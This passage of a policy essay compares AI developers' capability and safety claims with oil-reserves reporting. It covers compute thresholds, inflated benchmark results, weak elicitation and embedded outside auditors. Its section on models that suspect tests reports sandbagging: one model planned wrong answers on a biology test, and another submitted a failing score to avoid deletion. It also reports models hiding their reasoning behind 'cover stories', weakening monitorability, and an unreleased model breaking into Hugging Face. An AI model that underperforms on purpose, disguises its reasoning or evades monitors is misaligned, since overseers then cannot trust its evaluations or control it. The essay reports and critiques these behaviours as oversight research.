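EU developers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent. If a developer reports 9.3 × 10^24, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.5 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. The whole range falls under the 10^25 threshold only if the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24. The 30 per cent margin is three times the usual tolerance in a reserves audit. California's law doesn't specify a margin or a method of calculation.

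A 30 per cent margin of error is reasonable before training, when utilisation and even the length of the run are uncertain. It is harder to justify afterwards, when the developer has records of both. The Commission could ask for a second, more precise figure once training is complete, and could require a notification whenever the top of the estimated range crosses the threshold. Developers would then also report a few models that turn out to be below the threshold, but this would place little burden on them.

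A developer that always picks the lowest defensible assumption is not using its best judgement. A single estimate can't prove that a developer is doing this, but a group of estimates might. If the reported totals for many models were just under 10^25 and few were just over it, the Commission would have reason to suspect that developers were adjusting their assumptions. Developers below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission, so it would have to ask for their figures. It can, because most developers of general-purpose models must document their computing resources and energy use and supply the documents on request, though some open-source models are exempt.

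### What examiners and outsiders can check

Heim and Koessler, whom Casper and colleagues quote, count it among the advantages of compute that outsiders can verify it. But the available evidence varies in how much it can show:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | How many chips a developer rented, and for how long | Utilisation, and which model the chips trained |
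| Chip purchases | The most that the developer's own chips could do | Whether it also rented chips |
| Power use | Roughly how many chips were running | What they were calculating |
| Training logs | Chips, time and tokens for each run | Whether the logs are complete |

The run with 3,000 chips would produce a bill for 6.5 million chip-hours. If an examiner trusts the bill but knows only that utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent, the total compute lies between 7.0 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, a range of 25 per cent either side of the midpoint. That is about the precision the Commission asks of developers. The bill is good evidence because a separate company issues it, but a developer with its own data centres has no such bill.

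Electricity use gives a rougher estimate. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run uses about 9 million kilowatt-hours. An examiner who knew only this total, and whose assumed power per chip could be off by 20 per cent either way, would estimate between 5.8 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

Chip purchases are most useful for ruling out that a developer crossed a compute threshold. Even at full speed, 3,000 such chips would need 386 days to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer that had owned them for less than a year and used no others could not have crossed California's threshold.

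Of these records, only training logs directly connect operations to a particular model, but the developer writes and stores them. An examiner should therefore compare them with the bill or the electricity meter. Hours that were billed but not logged might be harmless experiments or training that the developer left out. Such comparisons need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand records, which rival states checking on each other may not have.

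Independent researchers have to estimate training compute from public information. Epoch AI, a research group, uses published details such as model size, data, hardware and training time, and grades its estimates by confidence. The best should be right to within a factor of about 3 in either direction, the middle group to within a factor of 10 and the most speculative to within a factor of about 30. If one of the best estimates is 2 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, so the estimate could not show that a model had crossed the EU threshold of 10^25. An estimate of 2 × 10^26 could, because the bottom of its range is well above the threshold. Such estimates can expose a tenfold understatement of compute but not one of 20 per cent.

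Employees may be the best source of evidence about small distortions, as internal emails were at Shell. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. California's law protects only staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. That may not include the engineer who adds up the compute, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a covered model and consider whether outsiders can verify that a model meets it.

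### Is compute still a useful filter?

Even accurate training compute figures may become less and less useful for judging what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that rules centred on individual models become less effective as more capability comes from outside the model. Users can let a model work longer on each answer, software companies can combine it with tools, and governments can give it secret data, all without adding to its training compute.

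A model with only 4 billion parameters performed as well as much larger reasoning models by using a new technique to combine its answers. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Earlier research found that specialised data could improve performance as much as using 1,000 times more training compute would. If that held for a dangerous skill, a model trained with 10^23 operations could match one trained with 10^26.

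These are selected cases, and a small model that matches a large one on some tests may be much weaker on others. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so training still matters a great deal. Many of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has to comply with such rules, but they want regulators to add to model-based rules rather than drop them.

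The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the best available starting point, because developers can estimate it fairly easily and know it early. On this view, the threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. Developers can object if a model above the threshold is not among the most capable, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is. For models that power AI agents, its guidance treats autonomy and tool use as possible deciding factors in designation.

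This is a good defence against the complaint that the threshold catches too many models, but a weaker one against the complaint that it misses some. A developer whose model is above the threshold has to report it, but the Commission has to find capable models below the threshold with its own small staff. California has no power to designate such models. Its legislators recognised that smaller models might become dangerous, but left that problem to future laws.

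The Commission also has to decide whether to change the threshold. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would soon exceed 10^25 FLOP and that experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the July 2026 amendments described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) don't include a new threshold.

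Raising the threshold would spare developers of ordinary models some work, but the Commission would also miss more distilled and heavily modified models. It would be better to keep 10^25 as the threshold for sending a short notification and apply the heavier duties automatically only at a higher level. The Commission would still hear about models between the two levels and could test any that seemed unusually capable for their compute.

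## What AI developers say their models can and cannot do

Regulators can use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but they still need tests to find out what those models can do. Developers run most of the published tests themselves. They benefit from high scores on useful skills, which attract customers and capital, and from low scores on dangerous skills, which can help them avoid expensive safeguards and release delays.

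### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems. Older models had solved less than 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, which created the test, ran the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 per cent.

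Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's test and could only suggest why their results differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons in its notes: OpenAI may have surrounded the model with better software, let it compute for longer on each problem, or used different problems. OpenAI probably used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

The selection of problems alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The released model solved ten per cent of the 290 problems, which is 29. If most of the original 180 problems were still in the larger set, and all 29 solved problems were among them, the model would have solved only 16 per cent of the original set.

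ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, reported that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. The early version scored 76 per cent on that test, and 88 per cent without limits on compute. The released version scored between 41 and 53 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement had contained two scores for o3, one of at most 10 per cent and one of at least 25 per cent. He didn't know how OpenAI had reached the higher score, but was fairly sure that the public couldn't get that performance from the model. Both scores may therefore have been accurate. The lower one is a bit like proved reserves, because customers could expect to get it under ordinary conditions. The higher one, which made the news,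 is more like the oil a company might recover if it could spend without limit.

OpenAI had also commissioned 300 of the test's problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. As a result, many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. The 10 per cent result makes it less likely that OpenAI broke this promise, since a model trained on the answers should have done better, but it is weak evidence about the December version.

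By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems in June and removed another 12. If a third of the answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67 per cent. So neither 25 nor 10 per cent was a sound measure of o3's ability, although Epoch AI had no obvious reason to favour a low score.

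Epoch AI now also reviews other organisations' tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 it rated one test as verified and three as flawed, and found too little information to judge another four. Unlike an oil auditor, who can usually take the measuring instruments for granted, an AI auditor has to check the test as well as the score.

### Meta's two versions of Llama 4

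LMArena, also called Chatbot Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second there, but Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one it released. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

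LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, which voters apparently liked. When LMArena adjusted for style, the model dropped from second to fifth place. The fall to 32nd place looks larger than it was, because many models in the ranking have very similar scores.

Meta had some defence. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put the word "experimental" in the model's name. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained the model on test questions. He blamed reports of uneven quality on services that had not yet set the model up properly. That doesn't explain why Meta advertised the rank of a model that nobody could download. In a statement reproduced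 by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, LMArena promised to update its policies and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). But by his own account he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models for years, and he was leaving to start a company based on a different technology. The messages Shell managers wrote about their reserves are much stronger evidence, because the managers were still publishing the figures at the time.

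A developer can also inflate a score without customising anything, by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena had let a few companies do this, and that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and chance gave each score a standard deviation of about 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points above the true level on average. With three versions, the limit that Singh and colleagues propose, the average gain would be about 8 points.

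The real gain may be smaller, because some versions are better than others and chance matters less as votes accumulate. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor whose models had received fewer comparisons, so they had a stake in the criticism. Their simplest proposal, that LMArena publish every score and let nobody withdraw one, is still sensible. Shell acted similarly to Meta when it changed its estimation method only for the fields where the change raised reserves.

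### How weak elicitation lowers a score

Companies that want a low score on a dangerous task can make less effort to get the model to succeed, without falsifying anything. Testers may leave out a tool that the task requires, mark an answer wrong because of its format, or let the model stop too early, all problems that a real attacker would fix.

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples of scores that rose when tests were repeated or results recalculated. When other researchers repeated a set of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the result rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

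More attempts can easily make that much difference. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 15 per cent and eight attempts, this gives 73 per cent. DeepMind's score may not have been a simple success rate, so the example shows only how much a test's rules can affect its result.

Which figure is fairer depends on the danger being tested. A hacking test should allow many attempts, because someone using a model to break into a network can see at once whether an attempt has worked and can easily try again. A biology test could reasonably allow fewer, because someone who receives eight different recipes for a pathogen may have no safe way to find out which one is right.

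Weak elicitation nearly always lowers a model's score. It is often an honest mistake, because testers have little time before a release, but a company that benefits from a low score has little reason to look for it. Outsiders could check for bias by comparing how hard a developer works on different tests. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models one attempt at AI research tasks in 2025. Glazer suspected that OpenAI might have given o3 large amounts of extra compute for FrontierMath. If so, OpenAI was trying harder on a test it wanted the model to pass.

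### Do the results support the safety conclusions?

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that when companies declared a model safe because of a test in 2025, they mostly did not state which score would have been too high, or why. OpenAI gave o3 four biology tests. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI called its models "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats, but did not explain how it knew that o3 could not already do this. It also wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional hacking challenges, although one of its systems had solved 70 per cent of them.

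The companies do not appear to have answered the article point by point, but their publications contain partial replies. Anthropic had scored one of its models at 0.21 on a set of research tasks, while METR, an independent evaluator, had scored the same model at 0.51. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable. That may be true, but it didn't explain the difference, which was far larger than the 0.03 gain Anthropic reported for its next model. DeepMind's recalculation was a better response because it corrected the method and produced a much less favorable number, which DeepMind published.

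One reader of the article offered a stronger defence. Tests that last a few hours don't measure long projects or learning on the job, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little use to a criminal. If so, the companies would be right to set very high thresholds. But if high scores don't indicate danger, the companies have to say what would indicate it, and they can't cite the same tests as evidence of safety.

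Stein-Perlman admits to picking the examples selectively and acknowledges that Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous hacking skills, even with good elicitation. The criticism therefore shows that the companies had failed to prove their models safe, not that the models were dangerous. Critics of OPEC who counted every unexplained barrel as false mistook a lack of proof for proof of falsehood.

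The examples are also more than a year old. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation, testing by outsiders and whether the model might underperform on purpose. Such sections are an improvement if they describe what the testers tried and what result would have changed the conclusion.

### Models that stay inside the company

Published scores mostly describe models that a company has released or is about to release. Anthropic and OpenAI also have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Madison Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new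 ones.

The sources were anonymous, and some may have hoped to influence a decision. A company can also profit from rumours that its models are too powerful to release, but the sources said they feared that executives would put profits before safety, so advertising seems an unlikely motive. Public events support part of their account. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

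Neither company denied the gap in its reply to Axios. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it.

The law only partly covers models that developers keep to themselves. California requires a developer to publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to others, so an internal model can go without a published report indefinitely. Regulators may still learn about its risks from confidential reports, but the public may not learn that the model exists. People who judge the state of AI from public scores will therefore tend to underestimate it.

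Developers could publish the scores of their best internal models every few months. They would object that this helps competitors, and the research on oil companies' disclosures suggests that this objection is reasonable. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed a compromise. Developers would tell only governments about current and planned training runs. They would share what they know about risks more widely, with independent experts and any other developer that does the same. This would keep commercial secrets from rivals, though governments would still depend on the developers' own tests.

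### Two accounts of Google's progress

Claims about how much AI speeds up the development of better AI are among the most important, because a large effect could leave regulators much less time to react. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and an internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

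The two statements can both be true, because the October report compared progress with its past trend, while Kavukcuoglu may have been comparing it with what would have happened without AI. Suppose the index rises by 10 points one year. The next year, as easy improvements run out, the same staff would add only 7 points without AI, but AI tools add another 3. Progress hasn't sped up, yet AI accounts for almost a third of the gain. The human share of code changes doesn't show how much AI speeds up the work either, because an engineer who steers every change may still finish twice as many with AI.

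The statements are harder to reconcile where they explain the same gains. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, and in October DeepMind credited this to more compute and organisational investment. If Kavukcuoglu meant that model too, the explanation had changed within weeks. The lab may have learned something new in between, or the language may have been looser because it came from an interview. But the cautious version suits an audience worried about losing control of AI, while the enthusiastic one suits customers and investors. DeepMind could clear this up by publishing an estimate of how fast the index would have risen without AI tools, and its method.

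### When a model suspects a test

A model may behave differently when something in the task indicates a test, whereas a rock formation doesn't change when someone drills into it to measure the oil. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) compares this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced the exhaust fumes. Volkswagen's engineers programmed that deception, but a model could pick up similar behaviour in training without any instruction from its developer, and it wouldn't need feelings or consciousness.

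Kovařík and colleagues use a simple calculation to show why it matters whether a model can recognise tests. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI programmer is "misaligned", meaning here that it deliberately writes insecure code in 1 per cent of tasks. If it passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000, because a misaligned model would almost certainly have failed at least one (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). But if a misaligned model would recognise every test and behave well in all of them, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

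Partial recognition also greatly weakens the evidence. If the model recognises 80 per cent of the 1,000 tests, only the other 200 provide any evidence. The chance that a misaligned model passes all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent, so a model that passes every test still has a 12 per cent chance of being misaligned.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, reports that in trials by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. Testers who relied on what the model wrote would have concluded that the problem was shrinking while it grew. However, a model can recognise a test without cheating in it, and most of these models may behave the same way whether or not they recognise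 one.

Models might deliberately fail capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the written reasoning of an earlier model, Claude 3.7, in a biology test whose documentation said a high score would prevent the model's release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that this looked like a test of its honesty and submitted the right ones. IAPS describes another model that worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Both models had been shown a reason to fail. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI had found by late 2025 that models could underperform when told to, but had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously.

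AISI has since become more worried about a related problem. On 2 December 2026 it reported, based on its tests of models before their release, that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)). Monitoring here usually means that one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning to stop harmful behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the announcement, reports that some of these properties had weakened faster than the institute expected.

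This finding is more credible because AISI doesn't sell models and so has less reason than a developer to flatter them. It means evaluators can rely less on a model's written reasoning to find out why it failed a task. It doesn't show that models have been failing dangerous-capability tests on purpose, or that any particular published score is wrong. More alarmingly, employees at AI companies told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story", but outsiders can't yet check this claim.

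Evaluators can respond by making tests harder to distinguish from real work and by comparing related skills. A model that solves hard problems throughout chemistry but fails easy ones about pathogens deserves closer examination, as Gorgon did when Shell was the only partner to book reserves there. The gap might have an innocent cause, since developers sometimes remove dangerous material from training data.

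### When a false safety claim is illegal

No single law requires developers to tell the truth about everything their models can do. Several laws cover parts of it:

| Law | Claims it covers | What makes a claim illegal |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from advanced models and how the developer manages them | It is materially false or misleading, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable |
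| US securities law (Rule 10b-5) | Statements that matter to investors | It is false or misleading, and the company knew or was reckless |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Claims that matter to customers | It is likely to mislead them, even without intent |
| EU AI Act | Information supplied to the European Commission at its request | It is incorrect, incomplete or misleading, through intent or negligence |

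California's rule is the most direct, but it wouldn't have applied to Meta's rank on LMArena because the rank had nothing to do with catastrophe. Consumer law fits that case better, because a statement can mislead customers even if the word "experimental" makes it literally true. The SEC used the securities rule against Shell, and that rule now matters more for AI because Anthropic has sold shares to the public. An investor who sues still has to show that the false claim was important and that the company knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

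Weak elicitation is hard to address under any of these laws. A developer that writes "our tests found no dangerous hacking ability" may be accurately reporting the results of careless tests. California's exception should not protect that developer, because it requires a statement to be reasonable as well as sincere, but the Attorney General would have to prove that competent testers would have tried harder. Without an accepted standard for elicitation, the developer could easily find an expert to say that its effort was normal. Watts's lawyers made a similar argument about Shell's reserves.

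The laws also make it safer to be vague. Someone can prove a company wrong if it writes "we consider this model dangerous if it solves more than half of these tasks", but not if it calls its model "below our threshold of concern" without giving the threshold. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to describe the thresholds they use for catastrophic risks, but it lets them decide how precise to be. Regulators should ask for a numerical threshold before the test, when the developer doesn't yet know which number would be convenient.

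## Outside auditors inside AI companies

Announcing a threshold before a test helps only if someone other than the developer can check the result. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, and six companies told the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Outsiders had already tested AI models, but often only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before customers get it, the danger depends as much on the company's monitoring as on the model, and a model may recognise a test. Apollo is a safety lab that does this kind of work, so it gains if companies want more of it. But the attack on Hugging Face supports its argument, because the problem arose much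 earlier in development and a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

### Three arrangements

Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside banks. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

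OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September too. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, are narrower:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within that run.
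- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are due to have outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

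| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Each company |
| Who pays? | Anthropic supplies equipment and office space, and wants evaluators who don't depend on it financially | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing | Each company hires its own auditor |
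| What may the auditor see? | Internal tools and data, much as an employee would | Selected models, records and staff | Not announced |
| Who can redact or delay the report? | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Not announced |
| Which standard applies? | Anthropic's own risk claims and thresholds | Mostly OpenAI's own safety claims | Minimum standards, due in January |
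| What follows from a bad finding? | METR publishes it, and Anthropic decides what to do | Transluce's full report goes to a board committee, and OpenAI decides what to do | No penalty, since the commitments are voluntary |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest terms. Transluce's staff can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the written reasoning of several models and many records of past training and tests. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good rule because a company that refuses an important request must then expect readers to ask why.

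Another term, which is much harder to defend, bars Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. These include OpenAI's most capable models, so the public would learn least about the most important ones. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, but it oversees the company for the foundation that controls OpenAI, not for the public.

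NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read employees' Slack messages. At Shell, internal messages revealed that managers knew about the doubtful bookings. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

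Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI instead presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the Accord. That may well be correct, because the Accord's pledge to work with "auditors or evaluators" is loose enough to cover a six-week pilot. The deadlines are also in an odd order, since companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know what minimum standards their controls should meet.

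### METR's review of one safety claim

The clearest example of what an outside review adds is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR and published on 20 October. It examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

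Anthropic's argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) has several layers. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if the first two arguments failed. An invented example shows how such layers combine. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, a 2 per cent chance that a model with such aims could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards would miss it:

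0.10 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less trust in the alignment training and the safeguards, and it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In the example, METR would be relying mostly on the 2 per cent. If a better model raised that figure to 40 per cent, the total risk would rise from 0.1 to 2 per cent, even with equally good training and safeguards. An assessment that rests on limited capability therefore needs repeating for each stronger model, and this one was already three months old when METR published it.

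The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Some of the withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader of the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. The private material weakened the support for the conclusion but did not overturn it.

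METR had not yet used its employee-like access. It had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced the new terms, and Jurkovic and colleagues call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it required no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so its agreement with Anthropic's assessment is much weaker than an auditor's approval of a company's accounts.

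METR had reached a similar verdict in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR agreed with the claim, but mostly because of evidence that had appeared since the models' release. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that an outsider can find without a theory of how models think.

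### What Anthropic withheld

METR had much more access in its next assessment of Anthropic, and the result was more worrying. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the factor might plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

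The public sentence was accurate if the central estimate was right. But 1.97 is only 1.5 per cent below 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. "About two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

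METR's own estimate was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. AI alone did not necessarily double the pace. If it accounted for 60 per cent of the increase, for example, the pace would still have risen by 40 per cent without it.

Outsiders can't check how METR reached these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

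In late November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused in a letter on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). Both letters appear in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

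Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping the evidence from competitors, especially if publishing it would speed up a race Anthropic wants to slow down, but that doesn't justify keeping it from everyone else. A parliamentary committee may leak it, but the UK's AI Security Institute already tests Anthropic's models and handles secret information. The institute could read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

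### What would an auditor audit against?

Auditors of oil reserves can compare a company's figures with a legal definition of "proved". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI evaluators have no comparable standard. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute. She therefore thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing". Researchers first need to see the evidence and debate it publicly so that standards can develop.

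This objection is strong against a certificate that calls a model "safe" but weaker against audits of plain facts. An auditor can check whether a company's monitors cover every internal use of a model, who can switch them off, and whether the company has reported every incident in its logs. The Accord's minimum standards for internal controls could include these questions. Good controls don't prove that a model is safe, and a clean report on them might give false comfort, as KPMG's letter did at Shell. But missing controls would be a clear finding even while researchers disagree about alignment.

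Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor tests the records and states that the accounts are fairly presented. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing suggested the accounts were wrong. METR's October review involved work closer to limited assurance, though METR did find problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for AI, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

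A published level would help readers, because "independently assessed" could otherwise describe anything from a week of reading to a year inside the company. The evaluators have started to standardise at least how they describe their working conditions. Transluce will document its own under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. This documentation shows how freely the evaluator could work, but it doesn't measure the model's safety.

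Auditors need skill as well as access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, according to EconoTimes. If a test is repeatable, a second team should be able to run it and get a similar result.

### Auditors who depend on the company

Companies already pay the auditors of their accounts and reserves, which sets a precedent for AI developers to pay theirs. Fees could fund much larger teams. Anthropic recently searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for security incidents. Six evaluators, each reading one record a minute around the clock, would need about 150 years to read them all. A team that size has to work from samples and automated searches, and it may have to rely on the company's own tools.

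The case against letting developers pay their auditors is that an auditor who expects to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. If an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for another five years, an unfavourable report that adds a 30 per cent chance of losing the contract costs it $3 million in expected fees. Canada's rules on oil reserves reduce this pressure by requiring the board to find out why managers want to replace a reserves evaluator.

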